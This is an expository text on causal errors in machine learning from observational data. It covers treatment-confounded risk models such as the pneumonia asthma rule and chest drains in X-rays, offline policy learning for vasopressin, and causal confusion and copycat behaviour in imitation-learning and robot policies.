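*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the strongest cases for learning treatment policies from records. The researchers used data on 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals to study when doctors should add vasopressin, a second blood-pressure drug, for patients in septic shock who already receive norepinephrine. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from elsewhere in the United States.

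The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of the outside patients, compared with the 31 percent in whom doctors started it, and would have done so earlier and at lower doses of norepinephrine. This is some evidence against simple confounding by indication, which would make the drug look harmful and lead the rule to use it less. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Results from an earlier randomized trial also suggested that vasopressin might help in less severe shock, though the evidence that its effect differed by severity was weak.

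Confounding could still explain the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden factor would be enough to explain the result if it were associated with both the doctors' agreement with the rule and survival by risk ratios of 1.46. Because death was common in these patients, the usual approximation estimates the risk ratio as the square root of the odds ratio. This gives 0.9, which inverts to 1.11, and the E-value is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46. The model had no information on the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. The researchers also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of more attentive care.

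The researchers also ran two checks where a real effect was implausible, one of them on whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered hours. Neither found a significant association, but the odds ratios were 1.17 and 1.10, with intervals wide enough to allow a bias about as large as the main result. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour periods or weighted every part of the reward equally. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14 percent got it in the recommended hour.

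A randomized trial would settle the matter, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say one should come before any bedside use. Such trials are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested their policies prospectively on people, one of them for insulin delivery in diabetes. Two others used simulators, and the remaining 45 relied entirely on past records.

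## Risk predictors that pick up traces of the response

The systems in the previous section learned which treatment to choose, but many others only estimate the risk of a bad outcome and leave the choice to a person. A hospital might use such a model to decide whom to admit, or which X-rays a radiologist should read first. Past responses to danger can distort these models too. If treatment usually prevented the outcome, a dangerous condition looks safe. And if the model's inputs include signs of the treatment, the model may only be detecting what staff had already noticed.

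### Predicting damage when people respond as usual

Suppose the fire log includes sizes, and the town trains a model to predict damage from size alone. The model predicts the average damage for each size, 9.5 thousand for a small fire and 110 thousand for a large one. Both figures are right as long as residents call the brigade as they always have. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls such predictions risks "under current care". But a large fire that nobody reports does 200 thousand of damage. The model estimates E[D | s], while someone deciding whether to call needs E[D | do(no call), s] and E[D | do(call), s].

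The difference matters once the town uses the predictions to withhold help. Suppose the town sends the brigade only to fires with expected damage above 150 thousand. The model predicts 110 thousand for a large fire, so the town does not send the brigade, and the fire does 200 thousand in damage. This happens even though the model included the confounder it needed and its prediction was accurate for the old conditions.

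Large fires still look worse than small ones here. The order reverses only if the response is very effective and nearly universal. Even if the brigade prevented all damage at the 180 large fires it attended, the 20 it missed would bring the average for large fires to 20 thousand, still above the 9.5 thousand for small fires. To reverse the order, the brigade would also have to miss fewer than 10 of the 200 large fires. Something close to this may have happened to pneumonia patients with asthma in American hospitals in the late 1980s.

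### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would cost less and be more comfortable for people with mild cases. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight statistical and machine-learning methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. The models used 46 characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and other illnesses, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, as about 11 percent did.

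All of these patients were already in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they acknowledged, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Assigning patients to hospital or home at random would have given better data, but they considered it unethical because some severely ill patients would have been sent home. They suggested randomizing the doctors instead, so that only some had the model's advice.

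One of the eight methods was a program that learned if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues described it in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). They tuned it to meet the project clinicians' standard that only about 1 percent of the patients it labelled low-risk should die. At one setting it labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. That met the standard, but all 1,521 had received hospital care, so the test could not show how many would have died at home. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

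Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the program one night learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Doctors had probably admitted most of them at once, possibly to intensive care.

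Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, are less tentative. They write that patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their risk of death fell below that of other pneumonia patients. Neither account reports how often patients with and without asthma received intensive care, so the explanation rests on the doctors' judgement.

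Admission alone can't explain the pattern, because the records contain only admitted patients. Earlier arrival, more intensive treatment, or a lower threshold for admission could explain it. If doctors admitted people with asthma and mild pneumonia but sent home similar patients without asthma, the asthma patients in the records would have been less ill from the start. The models adjust for recorded signs of severity, but doctors also see signs that the records don't contain. None of these explanations implies that people with asthma would be safe at home.

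### Why the project chose logistic regression

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the gap was only about 0.02, and in the 1997 comparison, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

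Logistic regression gives each characteristic a weight and adds up the weights. It too had learned to treat asthma as lowering risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number. They assumed the neural networks had learned the same thing, and knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns they had not found. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home. The project therefore went forward only with models that people could read.

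The group later collected better data. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. A neural network again predicted best. The researchers also changed the outcome from death in hospital to a "dire outcome", which included death within 30 days, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock.

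This new outcome could reduce the asthma problem, because a patient whom intensive care saved from respiratory failure counted as a success in the older data but as a dire outcome in the newer data. However, a patient who went to intensive care as a precaution and recovered would still count as a success, and the outcome now depended partly on how doctors tended to use intensive care.

### The 2015 reanalysis

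In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model. If p is the probability of death, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve fitted to one characteristic, and each fᵢⱼ is fitted to a pair. The curves can take any shape, unlike the straight lines of logistic regression, but a doctor can still plot each one and see how much a given age or blood pressure adds to a patient's risk. With 46 single curves and 10 pairs, the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees and are hard to interpret.

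The new model had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. It showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. After adjustment for the other recorded characteristics, the odds of death were more than 30 percent lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20 percent lower with asthma and 18 percent lower with chronic lung disease (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*).

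Caruana suspects that all of these patients received faster and more aggressive care, but there is reason to doubt this for chest pain. The 1997 paper lists the variable as "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing. Pneumonia can cause that pain, so the variable may reflect the type of pneumonia rather than a history of heart trouble and close medical attention. People can spot odd patterns in a readable model, but they still have to work out what caused them.

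An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. The records do not show how far to raise it, because they contain only outcomes under the care patients received. Caruana also warns that removing the asthma column does not solve the problem. The model could learn the same pattern from other columns, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to spot.

### Paradoxical risk near treatment thresholds

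Treatment can have the same effect on measurements such as blood tests. Doctors often begin a treatment when a result crosses a round number. If the treatment works well, patients just above the threshold may do better than untreated patients just below it, even though they are sicker. Lengerich and colleagues call this kind of reversal "paradoxical risk".

They looked for such patterns in the pneumonia records and in three versions of the MIMIC intensive-care database, which comes from a single hospital. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations and together span three decades. They fitted additive models built from decision trees, which can represent sudden jumps that smooth curves would hide, and applied two tests to each curve.

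1. To find jumps, they replaced the part of the curve around a possible threshold with a straight line. The test statistic is the log-likelihood of the recorded outcomes under the original curve minus their log-likelihood under the straightened one. A large value means that a jump fits the outcomes better than a steady slope.
2. To find reversals, they calculated the slope at each step of the curve, kept only its sign, and searched for points where the sign changed. They counted peaks but not valleys, because many measurements have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides.

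They repeated the fitting on 100 resampled versions of the data to see which features were stable.

One of the clearest results was for blood sodium, which has a healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre. In all three versions of MIMIC, the risk of death rose once sodium passed 145, began to fall at 150, and was lower above 155 than at 145. In the newest version, doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards. For creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, risk in the newest version was highest at 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell sharply above that. The use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6.

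The tests detect the shape of a curve but can't identify its cause. The matching changes in treatment support the researchers' explanation, more convincingly for sodium than for creatinine. People on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, and they could explain some of the fall. Lengerich and colleagues also suggest that extending the treatments to moderately ill patients might save lives. The curves alone can't establish this, since a treatment that helps the sickest patients may do less for others. The researchers say prospective studies are needed.

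Whichever explanation is right, a model that fits these records well will rank severe sodium excess as safer than moderate excess. A hospital that used this ranking to allocate treatment could take it away from the patients who were doing well because of it. The tests also cannot detect this problem in a yes-or-no characteristic such as asthma, which has no curve to examine, so someone has to notice that the effect has the wrong sign.

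### Chest drains in X-ray images

In all the examples so far, treatment changed the outcome, but it can also leave visible traces in the inputs. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model trained to recognise pneumothorax from labelled images can do well by detecting the tube.

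*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. He then labelled each pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain.

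| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

Drains were present in 80 percent of the cases, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network was weakest on untreated patients, who most needed a warning because a pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

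Doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, so some of the gap could arise because undrained ones are smaller and harder to see. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) sorted cases by size, which provides some evidence on this. CheXNet, a network of the same kind, did poorly on undrained cases in every size group, and did notably better as the proportion of cases with drains increased. Size therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

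Other researchers have also found this effect. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that a classifier trained on 24,000 images had an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Drains may also explain a difference between the sexes. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a classifier's accuracy differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001), but not when the test set contained equal proportions of men and women with drains (p > 0.1). A model that relies on drains will do worse for the group whose true cases less often have them.

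Models can avoid this weakness. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a model that did about as well on images without chest tubes, while the AUC of the other models compared fell by 5.3 to 8.8 percent. The researchers used their model, together with a program that read the written reports, to search 20,000 past examinations for cases that radiologists had missed, and a radiologist confirmed nine. A model that depended on chest tubes would be of little use for this task, because a patient whose pneumothorax was missed would not have been given a tube to treat it.

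More recent models can show smaller gaps. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) added a simple classifier to a model pre-trained on medical images and text. The classifier's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

This is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. The test appears to have compared drained pneumothorax cases with other drained patients. Drains can't help distinguish those two groups, so a model could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap. The drain labels were also poor. For images without pneumothorax, they came from an automatic system, which marked 46 percent of the images as showing drains. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that the system had labelled drain-free.

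### Test orders, ink marks and late alerts

Health records also contain subtler traces of what staff suspected. A doctor usually orders a test because something seems wrong, so the order itself is informative, whatever the result. The 2015 pneumonia model assigned a lower risk of death to patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy.

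That may be true, but these records can't confirm it. Cooper and colleagues explained in 1997 that the database stored a zero both for normal values and for values missing from the medical record, so a zero could mean that a doctor had ordered the test and the result was normal. The heart-rate column, for example, held a zero for 91 percent of patients and contained no values between 40 and 120 beats per minute.

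Timing caused another problem in the same database, which recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. Some of those values did not exist yet when a doctor was deciding whether to admit the patient, and some date from after treatment had begun. A model tested on them has information it would not have in actual use.

Ink in a photograph of a skin lesion can, like a chest drain, be a trace of a doctor's response, because doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove. If cancers in the training images have ink around them more often than harmless moles do, a classifier could learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. One way to check is to compare its scores for the same lesion before and after someone marks it.

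The measured accuracy of an alert that updates throughout a hospital stay can depend on when the evaluators read the score. An extreme example, using the fire log, would be an alarm meant to warn of large fires whose only input is whether anyone has called the brigade. Given the residents' habits, the alarm would go off for 90 percent of large fires and stay silent for 90 percent of small ones, giving an AUC of 0.90. But before anyone has called, the input is the same for every fire and the AUC is 0.5, so the alarm is accurate only once the brigade already knows about the fire.

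An alert for sepsis could look accurate for the same reason if its inputs include blood cultures or antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect an infection. Excluding scores after the official time of diagnosis does not remove the problem, because doctors may act on a suspicion hours earlier. A fairer test would use only the scores from before the first such order. It would still leave out patients whose doctors ordered tests early but treated them late, and the alert might have helped them.

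### Where a prediction under current care is enough

One could reply that the models are correct, since patients with asthma did die less often and an X-ray with a chest drain is more likely to show a pneumothorax. Caruana accepts this and says that whether a learned pattern is right depends on what people will use the model for. A health insurer forecasting its costs, like the fire insurer discussed earlier, should keep the asthma effect.

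A hospital planning how many beds it will need next month also has to forecast what will happen if doctors go on treating patients as they do now, so risk under current care is the right quantity. A researcher counting past pneumothorax cases in an archive could likewise let the model use chest drains as a cue.

These uses are safe only as long as the forecast does not change the care it depends on. If managers see that asthma patients rarely die and cut the intensive-care beds those patients had been using, the forecast stops being valid. The section on systems that learn from the results of their own actions also covers predictions that alter later outcomes in this way.

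Deciding whom to send home is different because it changes the treatment directly. The doctor needs to know the patient's risk at home, and the risk under current care understates it for anyone whom hospital treatment would have saved. A high risk under current care is also an insufficient guide, because it shows that patients like this one often do badly with the usual treatment but not whether more treatment would help.

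Van Geloven and colleagues argue that the widely used QRISK3 model has this problem. British doctors use it to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when deciding whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. Some people in the training data started taking statins during those ten years, and the developers ignored this, so a patient's predicted risk may be low partly because similar people later took statins. The risk without statins would be more useful for this decision. If that risk is low enough, the doctor does not need to know how well statins work.

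Adding treatment to the model as an input does not fix the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with PREDICT, a model that was developed from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand and includes the use of blood-pressure drugs as an input. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes such a drug, the model predicted a 15 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. When they changed only the answer about the drug to "no", the predicted risk fell to 11 percent. Stopping the drug would not be expected to protect her. People who take it are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, so this is another case of confounding by indication.

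Developers sometimes train only on untreated patients to try to predict risk without treatment. In the PREDICT example this would again give about 11 percent, because the people who did not take the drug were healthier to begin with. The opposite restriction is common for drastic treatments. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who received the treatment, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to inform decisions about starting it. Patients whom doctors had chosen for ECMO may differ from those still under consideration in ways the models do not capture.

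Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every machine-learning model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use, though he gave no count to support so broad a claim. He also described a case where even a perfectly readable model would not help. If a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, there is no overlap between treated and untreated patients, so its records can't show what the risk would be without aspirin.

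## Imitation learners that mistake effects of an action for its causes

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert by predicting the expert's recorded actions from what the expert observed. It needs no record of outcomes and never estimates whether calling the brigade raises or lowers the damage, so it can't repeat the mistake of the town's first system. But the policy has to identify what prompted the expert to act, and it can mistake an effect of the action for its cause.

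De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this mistake with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Two policies of the same design learn from the same recorded drives, one with the full view from the driver's seat and the other with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the policy with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the other brakes only when the light is on. Since the policy is now driving, the light stays off until the policy itself brakes. This is causal confusion, in which a cloned policy relies on correlates of the expert's actions that did not cause them.

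The same thing could happen with the fires. Suppose the town trains a policy to copy its residents. For each of the thousand fires, a clerk records the fire's size, whether anyone called the brigade and whether a siren was audible, but does so ten minutes after the residents decided. There was a siren at all 260 attended fires and at none of the other 740, so the rule "call if there is a siren" reproduces every recorded decision. The best rule based on size alone, which is to call only for large fires, reproduces 180 + 720 = 900 of them, so training selects the siren rule. In use, the policy has to decide before anyone has called, when there is no siren. It therefore never calls, and average damage is 48 thousand per fire, compared with 28 thousand under the size rule.

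### Why the light predicts braking

At each time step t, the policy observes a set of variables Xₜ and the expert takes an action Aₜ. Some of the variables, such as a pedestrian ahead, influence the action. De Haan and colleagues call the others nuisance variables. In their causal diagram, the previous observations and action, Zₜ = (Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁), influence everything in Xₜ. For example, the brake light is on because the driver was braking a moment ago. The pedestrian who was in the road then is probably still there, so the driver is still braking. Zₜ is thus a confounder that connects the light with the current braking through a backdoor path, although the diagram has no arrow from the light to the braking.

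At ten frames a second, a three-second stop for a pedestrian has 30 frames of braking. The brake light is on in all but the first, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on gets 29 of them right. Only the first frame of each stop, with the pedestrian in the road and the light still off, shows that the driver is responding to the pedestrian.

In the notation of the first section, P(brake | light on) is close to 1, but P(brake | do(light on)) is just the driver's usual rate of braking. Someone who switched the light on and off by hand would see that the driver ignored it. De Haan and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that a policy can match the expert's response to every such intervention only if it has identified the right causes.

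Using the wrong set does not hurt predictions on held-out recordings of the expert, because the light and the braking still occur together in them. Once the policy drives, its own actions determine Zₜ, and the correlation it learned no longer holds.

### The experiments of 2019

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. Two were MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and Hopper, which features a one-legged robot. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

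For each task, the researchers trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations. One version included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number among the inputs or as a symbol in the corner of the game screen. The other left it out or replaced it with random noise. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others but scored fewer points.

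The extra input in these tests was artificial. For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to imitate driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy saw an overhead view of the road, and another also saw the car's recent path. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts the recorded actions, so lower is better.

| | With history | Without history |
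|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted better but drove worse. The section on detecting the error describes a test based on this symptom. The collision counts are weak evidence on their own because their margins are ±5.72 and ±2.55. Wang and colleagues had not set out to test for causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues proposed it as the explanation, which the table alone can't confirm.

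### Searching for the right causes

On MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues could not find the true causes of the expert's actions by analysing the recordings. The two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654, so raw correlation could not separate them. When they held the previous moment constant, which is the standard next step, all three figures fell almost to zero (0.013, 0.019 and 0.027), with the nuisance variable highest. The simulated physics has no randomness, so the car's previous state and action fully determine its current state, which therefore adds no new information. A statistical search would identify none of the three variables as an influence on the expert.

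Their remedy therefore gathers new evidence, in four steps.

1. Split the observation into n separate variables. For game images, they trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that each capture a different feature.
2. Write each candidate causal graph as a string G of n zeros and ones, where a one means that the variable influences the expert. There are 2ⁿ such strings.
3. Train a single network for all of them. For every training example, draw G at random, set the variables marked zero to zero, and have the network predict the expert's action from the masked observation and G itself. The trained network behaves as a different policy for each G.
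4. Search for the best G, either by trial runs or by expert queries.

In a trial run, the policy for one graph G acts for a whole episode, and the researchers record its total reward. They fit a linear regression that predicts reward from the entries of G, use it to favour promising graphs in the next run, and finally keep the graph with the highest predicted reward. Thirty variables allow more than a billion graphs, but the search is practical because the regression assumes that each variable adds to the reward separately and so has only 31 numbers to estimate.

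When the researchers can query an expert, they first let a mixture of all the policies act. They then pick out the situations where the policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and score each graph by how well its policy matches the answers. In the driving example, the most useful question would be what to do when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off.

On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct causes within tens of episodes and brought rewards close to those of policies that were never given the previous action. A competing method that also learns by acting in the environment needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. On Pong and UpNDown, trial runs recovered all of the score lost to the extra input, though compressing the images had already lowered the scores somewhat.

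Querying the expert also identified the right causes on MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, the usual method of this kind. DAgger repeatedly asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner has reached, and needed hundreds of answers to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But expert queries did not work for de Haan and colleagues on the Atari games. The researchers suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor substitute for the game score.

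The method also depends on cleanly separated variables. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar inputs together by a fixed rotation, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Trial runs need a setting where failure does little harm. De Haan and colleagues suggest them for cases where nobody can put a human driver into dangerous situations to see what he does, but in a real car the trial runs would be dangerous too, because a policy that waits for the brake light gets a low score only by failing to stop.

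In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs neither expert queries nor rewards. They randomize only the starting state of each demonstration, then record the expert as usual. If the expert relies on an observed variable, some feature of the starting state should be statistically linked both to that variable and to the expert's actions soon afterwards. The method hides any variable without such a feature from the learner. Assuming, among other things, that irrelevant signals don't mislead the expert, they prove that the method never hides a true cause, though it may leave some nuisance variables in place. They demonstrate it on two simple control tasks.

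None of this helps when the expert responds to something the recordings omit. Pfrommer and colleagues mention a driver who reacts to honking, which the cameras can't record. A clone of the town's residents would have the same problem if the log it learned from left out fire sizes.

### Policies that repeat their last action

Covering a dashboard light is easy, but a policy that sees several recent frames can still infer the previous action from how the view has moved. Policies often need those frames because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is going. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. In a one-minute recording of this at ten frames a second, 599 frames have a predecessor, and a policy that repeats the previous action is right in 598 of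 them. It is wrong only when the light changes, but on the road that error would keep the car from ever moving off.

They call this the copycat problem and expect it when an expert's actions change slowly and recent frames reveal the previous action. De Haan and colleagues had created this form of causal confusion artificially in their tests.

To look for it, Wen and colleagues cloned experts on six simulated robot tasks, giving each policy the current and previous observations but hiding velocities. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. On every task, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. On Hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the clones as for the experts. The more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the lower its reward tended to be. Some clones controlling HalfCheetah, a running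 robot, never started to move.

Plain behavioral cloning scored higher with two observations than with one on five of the six tasks, so dropping the history is not a good remedy. The main fixes try to keep what is useful in the history while removing the previous action.

#### Removing the past action

Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder, which summarises the recent observations, and a decoder, which uses the summary to choose an action. They train a third network, the adversary, to recover the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the summary. They train the encoder both to help the decoder predict the expert's action aₜ and to prevent the adversary from recovering aₜ₋₁.

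Removing every trace of the previous action would also discard useful information, because the right action is usually the same as the last one. The adversary therefore also receives aₜ. Hiding what aₜ already reveals doesn't improve the encoder's objective, so the encoder removes only the additional information about the previous action from the summary. A further penalty on the amount of information in the summary discourages other irrelevant detail.

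With both parts, the reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, where the expert earned 1,780, and from 820 to 1,250 on HalfCheetah, where the expert earned 1,336. On Humanoid it reached only 671, while the expert earned 4,963. A version without the information penalty earned more than twice the reward of plain cloning on Hopper, even though its error in predicting held-back expert actions was about ten times as high, so choosing between the two by prediction error would have favored the worse one.

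#### Giving more weight to changes

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method worked less well on camera images. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared it with two alternatives in CARLA, a driving simulator.

One alternative, the keyframe method, gives more weight in training to moments when the expert's action changes unexpectedly. In the traffic-light recording, a policy that always repeats the last action is wrong only once in 599 frames. If the frame where the light changes counted as much as the other 598 together, the same policy would score only 50 percent.

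The other, Chuang and colleagues' own method, trains a separate module to predict the change in the action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, from recent frames, instead of the action itself. Training on this target does little to make the module's features encode the previous action. The policy combines these features with the current frame, but the policy's training signal doesn't update the module.

The researchers also tested how policies used earlier frames. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep driving, and replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. A policy that then chose to stop was probably repeating the previous action it inferred from those frames.

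| Method | Successful episodes in dense traffic | Stops after the history is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 | not tested |
| Recent frames, plain cloning | 34.1 | 40.9% |
| Adversarial removal | 31.2 | not tested |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 23.0% |
| Predicting the change | 52.0 | 16.2% |
| DAgger, 150,000 expert queries | 42.7 | not tested |

Adding history more than doubled the number of successes here, even with plain cloning. In many of the remaining failures, the car stopped for an obstacle and never started again. Each figure in the middle column is an average over only three trained policies, but the gap between plain cloning and Chuang and colleagues' method is large compared with the variation between runs.

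#### Following the expert's eyes

People tend to look at what matters for their next decision. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving in CARLA. They used the gaze data to map the important parts of each image. During training, they penalized any mismatch between this map and the regions where the policy's vision network was most active. The policy does not need an eye tracker after training.

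Across 15 Atari games, the gaze penalty raised scores over plain cloning by 13.0 percent on average, and by 27.1 percent when the screen also displayed the previous action. In DemonAttack, displaying the previous action cut plain cloning's score from 734 to 263, and the penalty recovered only part of the loss, raising the score to 437.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. An expert player has no reason to look at a number in the corner, so gaze can rule it out. But the past action can also show in the movement of the road or the ball, which gaze can't rule out because the player is watching it.

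### Causal confusion or feedback

Spencer and colleagues disputed the causal explanation in 2021. According to Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Spencer's group attributed the fault to covariate shift driven by feedback rather than to causal confusion. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, and it arises here because the policy's actions determine the inputs it receives next.

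De Haan and colleagues agree that nuisance variables cause harm only when the distribution shifts. But if feedback is the whole explanation, causes have no special importance. A cloned policy makes a small mistake, which leads to a situation the expert rarely met, and there it makes a larger one. An input that reveals the last action speeds this up, because each wrong action feeds directly into the next decision. The obvious cure would then be to collect data from the situations the policy encounters and leave the dashboard uncovered.

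Both the feedback account and the causal account can explain why the usual remedies work, so their success doesn't settle which is right. DAgger improves policies that can still see the previous action. The expert's answers cover new situations, which fits the feedback account, but they also include cases where the light is off and the right action is to brake, which breaks the misleading correlation. Hiding the previous action helps without any new data, which fits the causal account, but it also removes the route by which one wrong action leads to the next.

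A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Researchers could switch the brake light on and off at random in the recordings while leaving the road scenes and the driver's actions unchanged. This would break the correlation without adding new traffic situations. If the retrained policy then braked for pedestrians, its main fault would have been relying on the light. If small errors still grew into failures when the policy was given only the true causes as input, feedback would be the cause.

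Tests of a single decision also help, because errors have no time to build up. In Chuang and colleagues' test with frozen histories, which used scenes from recorded drives, plain cloning made the wrong choice in 41 percent of cases. The altered input was unusual, so this was still a distribution shift, although the policy's earlier mistakes had not caused it. Feedback may explain why a copycat car stays stuck for minutes, but the policy had already learned the wrong dependence.

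### Robots that misread how far a task has gone

The problem has persisted in vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They are built on models pretrained on large collections of images and text, but much of their robot training is still behaviour cloning.

In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three such models to pack a fast-food order in simulation. Every demonstration began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one before moving on to the fries, so a single remaining burger was an effect of the first step. When the researchers began an episode with only one burger on the table, the models skipped it and reached for the fries. The number of burgers left is a reasonable cue, but a person who walked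 in halfway through would also check what had already been packed.

The models had also learned to associate the start of an order with a burger. They were trained to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink, and their average success rates on these orders were 52.5 to 57.5 percent. When asked to pack fries and then a drink, they succeeded in 0 to 15 percent of trials and often grasped the burger first.

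A similar error occurs when a gripper closes but misses its object. In successful demonstrations, the arm always lifts after the gripper closes. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) ran 50 trials to test this with a model called π0.5, fine-tuned on such demonstrations. The model lifted an empty gripper or otherwise failed in 82 percent of them.

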